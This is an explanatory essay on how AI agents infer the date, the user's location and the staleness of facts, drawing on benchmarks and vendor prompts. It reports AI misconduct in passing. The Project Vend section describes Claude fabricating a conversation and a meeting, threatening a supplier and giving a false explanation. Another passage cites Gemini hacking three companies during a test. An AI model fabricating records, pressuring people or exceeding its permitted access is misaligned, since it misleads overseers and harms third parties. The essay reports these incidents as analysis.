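Another hypothesis is that this behavior comes from training against deceptive text. Attackers hide instructions in web pages and documents to take control of agents that read them, and developers train models to be suspicious of such material. A model could overlearn this and distrust anything surprising. The cases fit this hypothesis only partly. Gemini 3 rejected what Karpathy showed it, as the hypothesis would suggest, but then accepted the web pages it found itself, even though attackers usually hide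 their instructions in web pages. In February 2026 it also doubted a date in its prompt, where an attack is much less likely.

A simpler explanation is that the model's assumption about the year is hard to change. Van Adrichem and colleagues found a split between stated years and verb tenses. They did not test Gemini, but a similar split could produce a correct answer after a trace full of doubts. In *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues*, a user posted the model's comments on a long document. The comments correctly gave the current date as April 3, 2025, but then criticized the document for describing fires in January 2025 as past events, because the model took that month to be in the future.

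A model may take a surprising date for a test or a fiction partly because it tends to fall back on its training data when a prompt contradicts it. Google's *gemini 3 prompting guide* warns about this tendency, using the example of a prompt stating that crabs are fictional and have never existed. Falling back on training data is sensible in that case. But a true report about an event after the cutoff may contradict the training data just as directly, and the model has to tell the two apart. It could do so by asking whether the claim is about something that changes, like the name of a government department, or something that doesn't, like the existence of crabs.

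These explanations are compatible, and some of the cases may have had more ordinary causes. Participants in the Gemini 2.5 thread noticed that the model gave the right date in Google's consumer app but not in AI Studio, Google's site for developers. Some said this was because AI Studio had no tools switched on by default, but one insisted that the model had given the right date there a few days earlier and that something had broken.

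### Why it should not matter for conduct

An agent can decide how to act without settling whether it is in a test. Suppose it finds that a website's security certificate expires tomorrow, but suspects that the task is an exercise. It should renew the certificate either way, because renewing does no harm in an exercise and, if the task is real, prevents the site's visitors from getting security warnings.

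Tests can also do real damage. *Google confirms Gemini hacked into three companies during cybersecurity test months ago* (Schoon, 2026) describes an incident from May 2026 in which Gemini got access to the internet. Even if an agent in that position had correctly believed it was in a test, the three companies would still have been hacked.

In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic likewise asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing or observing it. Anthropic also asks Claude to be especially careful about concluding that a situation is unreal, and to consider what would be at stake if it were real.

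Doubt about the date itself can be a good reason to act differently. Suppose an agent has instructions to delete customer records after seven years, and the supplied date suggests that the seven years ended last week. If that date is wrong, the agent could destroy records that the company still has to keep. It should confirm the date before it deletes anything, whether it thinks the records are real or invented.

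## What "here" means and how to estimate it

An agent that deletes customer records after seven years needs to know the date and which country's law sets the seven years. Everyone involved in a run shares roughly the same "now", but "here" can refer to several places at once. Suppose a tourist who lives in Berlin is staying in Lisbon and opens the assistant on a London museum's website. The model runs in a data center in Virginia and looks things up on a server in Dublin.

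| Sense of "here" | In this case | A request that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Where the user is | Lisbon | "Will it rain here tonight?" |
| Where the computation runs | Virginia | "Does what I type here leave Europe?" |
| Which machine or file system the agent acts on | The server in Dublin | "Which files here are older than a year?" |
| Which product or company deployed the agent | The museum in London | "What are the opening hours here?" |
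| Which jurisdiction's rules apply | Depends on the question | "Is this legal here?" |

A user who asks "What are the opening hours here?" on the museum's website means the museum's hours, wherever they are. If the tourist types the same question into a general assistant while standing outside a pharmacy, the assistant needs the phone's position to within a few meters.

"Is this legal here?" is harder, because the jurisdiction depends on what "this" is. Portuguese law decides whether the tourist may carry pepper spray in Lisbon, but income tax mostly depends on where a person lives, so a tax question probably falls under German rules. Sometimes the country is not specific enough. *Place Matters* (2025) compares models' answers to legal questions about Los Angeles, London and Sydney. It names cities because local rules settle some questions about planning and traffic.

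For a coding agent, "here" usually means the current folder on a particular machine. Getting this sense wrong can do the most damage. For example, an agent may delete the files "here" because it believes it is on a test machine, when it is actually on the server that customers use.

### Whether a model has a location

A model served from many data centers has no single location, because its developer keeps copies of the weights at many sites. A particular run does have a location, since it happens on particular chips, but the company may process a user's first message at one site and the next message at another.

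The text a model receives normally doesn't indicate where its chips are, so the model can't infer their location, and it rarely needs to. The main exception is when someone asks where personal data goes, which the operator can answer.

An agent may try to find its location by looking up its own network address. The result shows the location of the machine that ran the lookup, which may be outside the data center running the model and far from the user. An agent that mistakes this for the user's location could recommend restaurants in Virginia to someone in Lisbon.

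An agent can also have the right addresses and still be wrong about whether it is physically there. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The system prompt included the addresses of the vending machine and the inventory. It also described the model as "a digital agent" that could have people at Andon Labs do physical work for it.

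According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the model invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee on March 31. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. It then claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the fictional address of the Simpsons, to sign a contract. The next morning it said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything, and it tried to send many emails to the company's security staff. Its notes then recorded a meeting, which never took place, in which security said someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. After giving employees this explanation, the model went back to normal.

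Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode, and one incident with an older model doesn't show how common such claims are. More location information would probably not have helped, since the prompt already gave the shop's location and described the model as digital. The model could truthfully have written "The shop is here in San Francisco", using "here" for the business it was running. Its mistake was claiming to have a body there too. The training text may have contributed, because nearly all the shopkeepers who wrote things like "I'll bring it over" had bodies.

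### Evidence for where the user is

Operators supply the user's location less routinely than the date. In Anthropic's apps, for example, the April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 includes the date but directs Claude to look for a tool to find the person's location. Without a tool, an agent has to rely on clues:

| Evidence | What it shows most directly | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit statement | Where the user claims to be | The user has since moved on, or is asking for someone else |
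| A location tool | Where the device is | The question is about a trip the user is planning |
| Time zone | How the device's clock is set | A traveler's laptop is still on home time |
| Language | What the user can write | The user is a migrant, a tourist or a second-language speaker |
| Spelling | Which standard the user or their software follows | A spell-checker or an AI model chose the spelling |
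| Currency | Where a price or salary applies | Several countries share the currency or its symbol |
| Network address | Where a database places the connection | The connection runs through a private network or a mobile carrier |

An explicit statement is usually the best evidence, if the agent reads it carefully. A user who says "I'm from Ohio" may have left Ohio years ago.

Some time zones narrow down a location more than others. A clock five and a half hours ahead of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) strongly suggests India or Sri Lanka, while a clock one hour ahead fits much of Europe and a large part of Africa. The zone's full name, such as "Europe/Zurich", is more informative than the number of hours.

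Browsers send websites a header listing the languages a person prefers, and W3C's *Is it a good idea to use the HTTP Accept-Language header* notes that many developers use this header to guess the visitor's region. The guess can be wrong, because someone from Brazil who moves to Japan may keep the browser in Portuguese for years.

Spelling is becoming less reliable as a clue to location. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) found that most models write American English when asked for English without a specified variety, and that asking for British English does not always remove the American forms. "Color" in a pasted paragraph may therefore come from a model that helped the user write it. Clues can also share a source, as dates from the same clock do. For example, a phone set to "English (US)" may produce both American spelling and American date formats.

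A network address is good evidence of a user's country but often poor evidence of their town. *Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) checked four databases that map addresses to places against known positions in 175 countries. The median error, depending on the database, was 3 to 16 km on fixed connections and 179 to 207 km on mobile networks. Each database assigns a single location to a whole range of addresses, and about 70 percent of the mobile ranges covered users more than 100 km apart. Such an estimate can help an agent work out which country's laws apply, but not find a nearby pharmacy.

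The databases gave the wrong country in fewer than 1 percent of cases. The error rate is probably higher in ordinary use, because Nabi and colleagues left out addresses that seemed to belong to shared connections or virtual private networks (VPNs), which route traffic through another location. For example, an employee in Paris whose company routes its traffic through Frankfurt will appear to be in Germany.

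### From French and a clock to a country

Bayes' rule can combine two weak clues into a fairly strong one. Suppose that in December a user writes in French from a device whose clock is five hours behind UTC, and the agent has no other evidence of the user's country.

Unicode's *Language-Territory Information* lists estimates of how many people in each country are fluent in each language. The French entries add up to about 332 million people. France has 66 million of them (20 percent), the Democratic Republic of the Congo has 59 million (18 percent), and Canada has only 11 million (3 percent). Language alone therefore makes France the most likely country, but with a credence of only 0.2.

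The clock nearly rules France out, because French time is one hour ahead of UTC in December. Assume that 90 percent of Canada's French speakers live in the zone five hours behind, along with all of Haiti's and half of those in the United States. Assume also that one device in 2,000 elsewhere has this setting, perhaps because the owner has just flown home. Multiplying the number of speakers by the chance of the setting gives each country's weight, and dividing by the total gives the credence:

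| Country | French speakers (millions) | Chance of this clock setting | Weight | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 11 | 0.9 | 9.9 | 62% |
| Haiti | 4.9 | 1 | 4.9 | 31% |
| United States | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 6% |
| Everywhere else | 314 | 0.0005 | 0.16 | 1% |

These credences treat every French speaker as equally likely to be using the model, but use varies widely by country. Anthropic found that Canada's share of Claude use was 2.9 times its share of the working-age population, while Nigeria's was only 0.2 times. If the United States has the same ratio as Canada, Haiti has the same ratio as Nigeria, and everywhere else has a ratio of 1, multiplying the weights by these ratios raises the credence for Canada to 88 percent and lowers the one for Haiti to 3 percent. The United States gets 8 percent.

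The result is approximate, since Unicode's figures are themselves estimates and include second-language speakers. Many French speakers in the United States would write to a model in English, so 8 percent is probably too high. Still, the change from 31 to 3 percent for Haiti shows how much the estimate depends on who uses the product. An operator with its own usage figures should use those instead of population figures.

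88 percent confidence is enough to decide which country's holidays to list first, but not to tell someone without qualification how long they have to appeal a court ruling.

### When the place changes the date

Even with a perfect clock, an agent needs to know the user's time zone to work out the user's date. Suppose a server's clock, set to UTC, shows 23:30 on December 5, 2026, and the user is in Auckland. New Zealand is 13 hours ahead of UTC in December, so the user's clock shows 12:30 p.m. on December 6. If the user asks for a table "tomorrow", the right date is December 7. An agent that counts from the server's date will book it for December 6, the user's current date.

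At that time of year, Auckland and UTC are on different dates for 13 hours of every 24, so an agent that uses the server's date will be wrong for more than half the day. For an hour each day, people are living on three different dates. At 10:30 UTC on December 5, for example, it is still December 4 in American Samoa and already December 6 on Kiribati's Line Islands.

Sometimes the date that matters is the one in a place other than the user's. If the person in Auckland must apply to a London university by the end of December 6, London time, they have 24 and a half hours left. Place also affects how to read a written date, since 03/04/2027 is March 4 to most Americans and April 3 to most people in Britain.

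An agent's estimate of its location can also depend on the date, because many countries change their clocks in summer. A device one hour ahead of UTC could be in France but not Britain in December, and the reverse is true in July. An agent that is wrong about the month can therefore infer the wrong country even when it has the correct UTC offset.

### The country that models assume

Models often answer as if they knew the user's country. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman et al., 2026) tested 32 models in 12 languages on 44 questions that named no place, such as "What is the national emergency phone number?" and "What is my time zone?" In the 11 languages other than English, half of the replies included the answer for the United States. On average, that answer was correct for only 26 percent of the places where people speak those languages.

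Much of this excess came from the 17.5 percent of replies in which the model gave a suitable local answer and added an unneeded American one. In 6.5 percent of replies, the American answer replaced the local one. For example, a model asked in French when the constitution was signed answered September 17, 1787. In another 8.7 percent, the model chose the American option from several valid ones. For example, a model asked in Spanish for the emergency number replied "911", which is right in Mexico but not in Spain.

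Mor-Lan and colleagues also compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions. The instruction-trained versions gave American answers more often, apparently because they listed more answers per question and usually included the United States. This training also tended to make models treat countries that share a language more evenly, though large countries still had an advantage. In Spanish, models over-represented Mexico, Spain and Argentina and under-represented Honduras and Bolivia.

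For law and public services, the country a model assumes depends on the prompt's language. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven American and Chinese models 60 short topics, such as "Legal protections against discrimination", in English and Chinese. When the prompt demanded a single answer, 74.5 percent of the English replies used American rules and 53.3 percent of the Chinese replies used China's. The developer's country doesn't explain this, because under the same instruction the Chinese models used American rules for 81 percent of the English topics, compared with 70 percent for the American models.

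When they weren't told to give one answer, the American models used American rules for only 29 percent of the English topics. Most of their other replies compared countries or stayed general. The instruction to give one answer contained no information about the user's location, so it only made the models guess more often. Most real questions are much longer than these topics and may contain better clues about location.

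*WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on English questions that people had asked chatbots. About 9 percent of answers took an American perspective when nothing in the question called for one. This is unsurprisingly lower than the 74.5 percent, because many everyday questions, such as which foods are high in protein, have the same answer everywhere. With web search, the overall rate rose to 13 percent and only one model improved significantly, which may be because a search can find any country's rules but does not show which country the user is in.

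A hidden assumption about place can affect medical advice too. Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, described the same patient to Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages. The patient had had a headache for two weeks, with blurred vision and nausea. Wong ran each version 30 times and counted how often the model recommended the emergency room, then added a sentence placing the patient in the United States:

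| Language | No place given | United States stated |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30% | 40% |
| Arabic | 30% | 90% |
| Chinese | 20% | 97% |
| Spanish | 13% | 70% |
| Hindi | 0% | 73% |
| Japanese | 0% | 47% |

The model rated the symptoms about equally severe in every language. When Wong placed the English-speaking patient in Tokyo, the rate fell from 30 to 7 percent. Wong concludes that the model infers a country from the language and applies that country's medical customs, without mentioning this in its stated reasons. A Hindi speaker in San Francisco could therefore get advice suited to India.

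That explanation is probably incomplete. Once the model had the patient's country, the language should have stopped mattering, but the rates still ranged from 40 to 97 percent. The test also covered only one model and one set of symptoms, and no doctors judged which advice was right. Still, the test shows that one sentence about place can change a recommendation more than the choice of language does.

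### Whether it is fair to guess

Some people object that using a person's language to guess their location is intrusive or stereotypes them. The objection about intrusion is to how the agent got its evidence. Someone who turns on location sharing expects the agent to use it, but may not expect the agent to work out their home country from their spelling mistakes.

An agent can stereotype users even when it relies on clues they wrote openly. Wang and Suresh point out that immigrants and international students often write in the language they find most comfortable, whichever country's rules apply to them. Names are worse evidence because families keep them for generations after moving. Names can also influence answers that have nothing to do with place. In an example from *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026), Gemini 3.1 had to describe the quantity of eggs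 in a picture of a basket. It normally chose "some", but it chose "half" when the user was called Lucas and mentioned samba. It went back to "some" when the conversation stated that the country was Brazil.

Assuming a default country is also a guess. A model that answers every tax question with American rules has guessed that the user pays tax in the United States, without looking at any evidence. According to Anthropic, the United States accounts for 21.6 percent of Claude use, so this guess would be wrong nearly four times in five if tax questions were spread evenly across that use. Americans make up a larger share of people who write in English, but the mistakes still happen. Wang and Suresh cite a report that Canadian accountants were having to correct AI-generated advice based on American tax rules.

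The reply is right about answers that commit to one country, but an agent can often avoid committing. It can explain what most countries have in common, give the rules for two or three likely ones, or ask where the user is. When it has to choose, using the user's language and time zone is fairer than always assuming the United States, because the choice then depends on something about the user. The agent should estimate only the user's location, not their ethnicity or religion, and drop the estimate as soon as the user corrects it.

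Even a well-calibrated guess works less well for some people than for others. In the French example, an agent that always chose Canada would be right 88 percent of the time but wrong for every user in Haiti. If its answer begins with "In Canada", those users can at least see that it doesn't apply to them.

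## When to check the time and what to say when unsure

An agent may be 88 percent sure that a user lives in Canada, or may estimate that today is 15 or 16 months after its training cutoff. Whether it should act on such an estimate depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how easily it could look up the answer.

### The rule for checking

An agent should check when

chance of being wrong × cost of the error > cost of the check

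Suppose confirming a deadline takes a minute of the user's time, and working to the wrong deadline would waste an hour. The agent should ask if the chance of being wrong is more than 1 in 60. Reading a clock takes about a second, so with the same hour at stake, the threshold falls to 1 in 3,600. No estimate from a training cutoff is that reliable, so an agent that has a clock should read it whenever the date matters to the task. It has no reason to check the date when giving a recipe for lentil soup, which is the same in any year.

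The rule assumes that the check always gives the right answer. If the check sometimes fails, the agent should count only how much it reduces the chance of error. A check is also worthless if every result would lead to the same action. For example, an agent that can renew a security certificate for free should renew it whether it expires tomorrow or expired yesterday. The check also has to fit the question. A clock can show that a remembered version number is fourteen months old, but the agent has to search to find the current one.

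Calling a tool is usually less disruptive than asking a person, so the agent should try tools first. Anthropic similarly instructed Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 that if a tool could supply missing information, Claude should call it before asking the person.

Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, studied a version of the rule in which each check shrinks the reward for a correct answer. If a search multiplies the reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1, the agent should search when

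γ × chance of being right after searching ≥ chance of being right now

If searching always gives the right answer, the agent should search whenever its chance of being wrong is at least 1 − γ, the share of the reward lost by searching. For the model with a June 2026 cutoff, the best guess for the year is right in 67 percent of runs. If a clock is right 99 percent of the time and reading it reduces the reward by 5 percent, the expected reward from reading it is 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94, compared with 0.67 from guessing, so the agent should read the clock.

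Models did not learn to make this trade-off well through ordinary prompting or reinforcement learning (training by reward). They did better when Ding and colleagues put estimated probabilities in the prompt. In a simple puzzle about finding a prize in one of several boxes, even a small reasoning model could follow the best strategy once it had the probabilities. An operator could therefore help an agent by telling it how often a given source is wrong.

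### How quickly facts go stale

The chance of being wrong about something the agent looked up earlier depends on how old the information is and how often it changes. If changes come at random at a steady average rate,

chance that the fact has changed after time t = 1 − e^(−rate × t)

To see why, divide the time t into n short steps. The chance of a change in each step is about rate × t ÷ n, so the chance of no change in any of them is about (1 − rate × t ÷ n)^n. This approaches e^(−rate × t) as the steps get shorter.

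Suppose an airport changes a flight's gate every five hours on average, a rate of 0.2 changes per hour. Two hours after the agent looked up the gate, the chance that it has changed is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33 percent. The chance is below 40 percent, even though the gate changes 0.4 times in two hours on average, because it sometimes changes more than once in that time.

The agent can also use the formula to decide when to check again. If checking takes one minute and walking to the wrong gate wastes 20, the agent should check once the chance of a gate change passes 5 percent, which happens after about 15 minutes.

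The next table uses rough, assumed rates for four kinds of facts:

| Fact | Average time between changes | Changed after 2 hours | Changed after 3 days | Changed after 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departure gate | 5 hours | 33% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Latest version of a software library | 2 months | 0.1% | 5% | almost 100% |
| Head of government | 4 years | under 0.01% | 0.2% | 28% |
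| Capital city | 500 years | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.3% |

The 16-month column roughly describes a model that has only its training data. Some of these figures change little when the model doesn't know its exact age. For example, the chance that a country has a new head of government is still 28 percent when averaged over all the dates on which such a model might be running. A model can therefore be fairly confident about who is in office without knowing the month.

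Many changes do not come at a steady rate. A US president's term ends on a date known years ahead, and a certificate stays valid until a set expiry time, so for these the agent should use the schedule. Gate changes probably cluster in the hours before departure. A fact can also change back, as when a shop sells out and restocks, so the formula can overstate the chance that the old information is wrong.

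### Confidence that falls with a fact's age

The idea that a model should be less sure of older facts, especially those that change often, goes back to Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*. They gave the example of Alaska, whose capital will probably be the same in twenty years but whose governor is almost impossible to predict that far ahead.

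Researchers trained versions of Google's T5 model on news articles from 2010 to 2018. For one version, they put the year of publication at the start of each text. They then asked the models 86 questions about later years. The questions covered facts that change often (the host city of a yearly basketball game), rarely (the city an athlete plays in) or practically never (the location of a landmark). They measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many answers and low when most of the probability is on one.

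A comparison model without this news training had the same low entropy for every kind of question and every year, so its predictions were as confident about the basketball game as about the landmark. In the models trained on news, entropy rose for later years, most of all for questions about things that change often. In the version trained with dates, entropy for the other two kinds of question was nearly constant until 2022 and then rose for both, though it should have stayed flat for landmarks.

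In another test, Dhingra and colleagues took facts that the models had right for 2018 and asked about later years. Confidence in the old answer fell faster for facts that had several correct answers between 2010 and 2020, particularly in the version trained with dates. That version had apparently learned something like different rates of change for different facts, as the staleness formula requires. But the researchers wrote the 86 questions by hand, and entropy also depends on how many answers are possible, so the test is better evidence for the general pattern than for any exact rate.

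Later work has mostly measured confidence without the effect of age. Ding and colleagues compared a model's stated confidence with its accuracy on questions about little-known subjects, and the two differed by 62 percentage points on average. After they rescaled the stated figures using examples with known answers, the gap fell to 3 points. Qian and colleagues found that GPT-5 understated its knowledge of dated economic facts, while Llama 3.3 overstated its own. Neither study measured whether confidence falls as the date in the prompt moves further past the cutoff. Until someone does, it is safer to give an agent explicit rates for the facts it uses most than to rely on its own confidence.

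### TicToc

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models consider both the age and the kind of information when deciding whether to look it up again. Its dataset, TicToc, has 1,864 conversations in 76 settings. In each, an assistant uses a tool to get information or to make a change, such as a booking. Later, the user asks a question that the assistant could answer from the earlier result or by calling the tool again.

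Each conversation has three versions that differ only in their timestamps. The gap before the last question depends on how fast the information changes:

| How fast the information changes | Example | Short gap | Medium gap | Long gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | List of UN members | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| Moderately | Hotel rooms and prices | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| Quickly | Stock market orders | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

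The actual gaps vary around these averages. At least five people judged each of the 5,592 versions. They could choose a direct answer, a new tool call, or one of two options for being unsure. The researchers instructed them to weigh the time elapsed and how fast the information changes, which are the two inputs to the staleness formula. The researchers kept the 3,016 versions with clear judgments.

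Each of the 18 models received a score that averaged two rates: how often it called the tool when people wanted it to, and how often it answered directly when they did not. A model that always calls the tool, or never does, scores 50 percent, the same as guessing.

Without timestamps, the three versions of a conversation are identical and a model cannot tell three seconds from three hours, so most models scored close to 50 percent and the best only just passed 55. With timestamps, OpenAI's models and some of the larger Qwen3 models improved, but none scored above 65 percent. Most models called the tool more often both when people thought it necessary and when they thought it unnecessary, so their judgment of when to call it improved little.

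Trouble subtracting dates does not explain this. When the researchers wrote the elapsed time into the message, as in "2 minutes passed", most models did no better and a few gained at most 4 points. Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even among conversations with similar time gaps. The models may have been treating the number of messages as a measure of elapsed time.

Reasoning before answering made little difference in the Qwen3 models. Fewer than 4 percent of their reasoning traces contained a timestamp, and at most 16 percent contained any word from a list of time-related words. The models can do arithmetic with dates when asked to, but they rarely did so in these traces. In the second-smallest model, a quarter of the traces contained a decision to answer directly, followed by a tool call anyway. These cases accounted for 61 percent of its unnecessary calls.

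A general reminder in the system prompt to be aware of the time had almost no effect. A longer prompt with worked examples clearly helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini but few of the other models. In one example, a plant sensor needed another reading after four days but not after five minutes.

Further training worked much better. Cheng and colleagues trained five open models of up to 8 billion parameters on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, giving more weight to cases where the judges agreed strongly. All five improved greatly on 26 settings that were not in the training data, so they had learned more than the right answers for the training settings.

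The scores measure agreement with people's sense of when to check, which may differ from the best policy. The judges did not know whether the information had changed, and nobody told them how serious each kind of mistake would be. Needlessly asking for a patient's pulse is a much smaller mistake than relying on an old reading, but both count equally in the score. The 18 models are also old, and newer ones may use timestamps better.

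### Agents and their own running time

Agents also have trouble judging how long their own work takes. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) explains that a model can learn how long it has been idle only from the input it receives afterward. While it writes, it could in principle estimate the elapsed time from its speed and the number of tokens it has produced. The number of tokens in the input doesn't show how much time has passed, because a user can paste a long passage in a second.

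*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found that models from four families predicted their own tasks would take four to seven times as long as they did. They predicted minutes for work that took seconds, as if a person were doing it. After finishing, they also misjudged how long they had taken, by about a factor of ten in either direction.

More recent agents do better, though mainly because they can consult a clock. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, gave three agents 222 tasks and told them how long to work, from one minute to 60 hours:

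| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical error in following the request | Typical error in forecasting a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.2 times | 2.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.8 times | 3.8 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.9 times | 2.6 times |

The forecasts come from a separate test without a time limit, and most were too high. Each of the three agents had a median forecast of 15 minutes, but their median running times were between 6 and 13 minutes. Astra was far ahead at keeping to a given time but only average at predicting how long a task would take, so these are evidently different abilities.

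A clock does little to help an agent meet a time limit if the agent first checks it partway through the task. In one run, Fable 5.1 had 75 seconds to answer a hard question, but it thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock and answered after 15 minutes.

The researchers also asked the agents how long a finished task had taken. Sol's estimates were typically within 7 percent when the record of its work still contained timestamps and other signs of time. When the researchers removed these, its typical error rose to a factor of 5.4, and the other two agents were off by a factor of about 2.6. Short quiz questions caused much of this error, and without them the factors were between 1.4 and 2. The agents had been reading the time from their records, which is sensible but works only if the software keeps those records.

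In *ChronoState*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) recommend using ordinary code instead of a language model for simple time checks, such as whether stored data has expired. They also trained a small Qwen model to choose an action from a description of the situation and the seconds elapsed. When the prompt included the elapsed time, the model chose correctly in 98.9 percent of situations like those in its training.

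Another version received the elapsed time directly in the model's internal activity. Its accuracy was 93 percent with the correct time, 55 percent with no time, and 33 percent with times taken from other examples. A model that has learned to rely on a clock can therefore do worse with a wrong time than with none.

### Tasks that cross midnight or resume after days

A task that starts at a random time of day and lasts an hour has a 1 in 24 chance of crossing midnight. For an eight-hour task the chance is 1 in 3, and a 60-hour task always crosses midnight at least twice. On a server set to UTC, midnight may fall in the middle of the user's working day.

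An agent should read the clock when it starts a task and again when it writes a date, because the date may change in between and it may need both dates. Suppose a shop owner asks for a report on "today's sales" at 11:30 p.m. on December 31, 2026, and the agent finishes at 12:20 a.m. The report covers December 31, but the agent wrote it on January 1, 2027. If the agent uses one date for both, it will put either the sales or the report in the wrong year.

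Relative dates in a request count from when the user wrote it. A user who asks at 11:50 p.m. on December 5 for an email to go out "tomorrow" means December 6, even if the agent first reads the message at 12:10 a.m. Converting such words into full dates at the start keeps their meaning from changing as time passes. Close to midnight, people also say "tomorrow" to mean after they have slept, so if the day matters, an agent working at 12:10 a.m. should ask which date the user means.

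When a conversation resumes after three days, its text may look as if no time has passed. If the agent knows the length of the gap, it can move its earlier estimate of the date forward by that amount. Otherwise it should look for a clock first. It can then recheck earlier results that change quickly, such as a flight's gate or a hotel price, and keep stable ones, such as the list of UN members. It should also recheck files that other people can edit.

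Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) tells Claude that users can switch models during a conversation, so an earlier message that states a different knowledge cutoff may still be accurate. An agent that takes over from another model should estimate the date from its own cutoff and should not treat the earlier one as an error.

### Refusing, stating and estimating

When a user asks for the date, a model can refuse to name one, state one without qualification, or give its best estimate and explain what the estimate is based on. The right choice depends on the model's evidence and on how exact the date has to be.

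If a working clock shows December 5, 2026, the model should give that date. A warning that language models cannot know the date would add nothing and might make the user doubt a correct answer. Stating an exact date without a clock is a serious mistake, as when Cursor's assistant named a precise day in February 2024.

Without a clock, the model with a June 2026 cutoff has a 67 percent chance of being right if it guesses that the year is 2027. Its best guess for the month has only about a 6 percent chance of being right, and its best guess for the day about 0.2 percent. It should therefore offer the year and decline to name the day. A good reply would be, "It's probably 2027, but I don't have a clock and am estimating from training data that ends in mid-2026."

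If the agent explains how it estimated the year, a wrong estimate does less harm, because a user who can see a calendar will notice the error and know where it came from. The estimate is about twice as likely to be right as wrong, so even without an explanation, refusing to name a year would be better only if a wrong year did more than twice as much harm as a right one did good.

The model should refuse to give a date when only an exact one will do and the user might rely on it without checking it. In a contract, for example, the model should leave the date blank, tell the user it has done so, and explain how to get the date.

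The model can answer in a fourth way when it remembers a fact, by attaching a date to it. "As of June 2026, the prime minister was X" will still be true in 2030 if it was true when the model learned it. The model can also say how likely the fact is to have changed, which depends on the kind of fact. It might say that a prime minister is probably still in office and that a software version has almost certainly been replaced, but give no such warning for a capital city.

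### Anthropic's instruction

In the April 2026 version of its published instructions for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic tells Claude to answer as "a highly informed individual in January 2026" would when talking to someone from the current date. The model's reliable cutoff is the end of January 2026. For current news and officeholders, Claude should give the latest information it has, acknowledge that this may be outdated and direct the person to web search. Without search, it should avoid agreeing with or denying claims about events after its cutoff. It should mention the cutoff only when relevant.

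Later versions keep this structure. In June 2026, Anthropic shortened the text for Claude Fable 5 to say that Claude "neither confirms nor denies" later claims it cannot verify. In September, it added for Fable 5.1 that if Claude has "no real basis" for a specific fact or figure, it should say it doesn't know instead of guessing. The November 9 version for Claude Opus 5, whose cutoff is the end of May 2026, uses the shorter text without that addition.

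The comparison with an informed person works well because it keeps the cutoff and the current date separate. Someone from January 2026 who knew they were talking to someone from December would expect to have missed a lot of news and would assume the other person might know more than they did. They would not call a report of that news fake or insist that it was still January. ChatGPT's flat denial of Maduro's capture would break the instruction, as would Gemini's suspicion that ordinary news from 2026 was satire. Anthropic's prompt covers what to tell the user, while Google's suggested prompt is about which year to use in searches.

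The rule against confirming or denying claims about events after the training cutoff is cruder than an informed person's judgment. Such a person would think it very likely that a web browser had a new version, but would be astonished to hear that France had moved its capital. Claude can make the same distinction without confirming or denying either claim, but a model that follows the rule's wording closely may answer both with "I can't verify that". The user then doesn't get to use what the model knows about how often such things change.

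A model may have learned about events after its reliable cutoff. Anthropic gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 a reliable cutoff of August 2025, but its training data runs to January 2026. If a user mentions something from October 2025, Claude may recall it and still have to decline to confirm it. Caution is reasonable because the training data covers those later months thinly, but it would be more useful for Claude to say that it recalls some reports of the event and may have missed later ones.

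Anthropic gives no figures alongside these prompts for how closely Claude follows them. Experiments with assigned cutoffs give some reason to doubt that it follows them closely, because models kept to the cutoffs much better when asked directly about a later event than when the event mattered only indirectly. Claude may also have other instructions on searching. When Willison asked Claude Fable 5.1 about its prompt, the model described blocks of text that are not in the published version, including guidelines on web search.

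### When nobody supplies the date

The instruction depends on software filling in the current date, which Anthropic's apps do but its API does not. If a developer copies the wording without adding a date, Claude would know to answer like someone from May 2026, but not when the person it is talking to is living. The published text has no fallback for this case.

A model without a date could use the range of dates it estimates from its cutoff. It would then answer much as a model with a date does, but with more uncertainty about what might have changed. This is compatible with the September sentence about guessing. A training cutoff and the usual length of a model's service provide a basis for naming a year but not a day.

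A developer can avoid most of the problem by automatically adding the current date and time zone to each request. In a long conversation, each message should have its own timestamp, because a single date at the top does not show when days have passed between messages.
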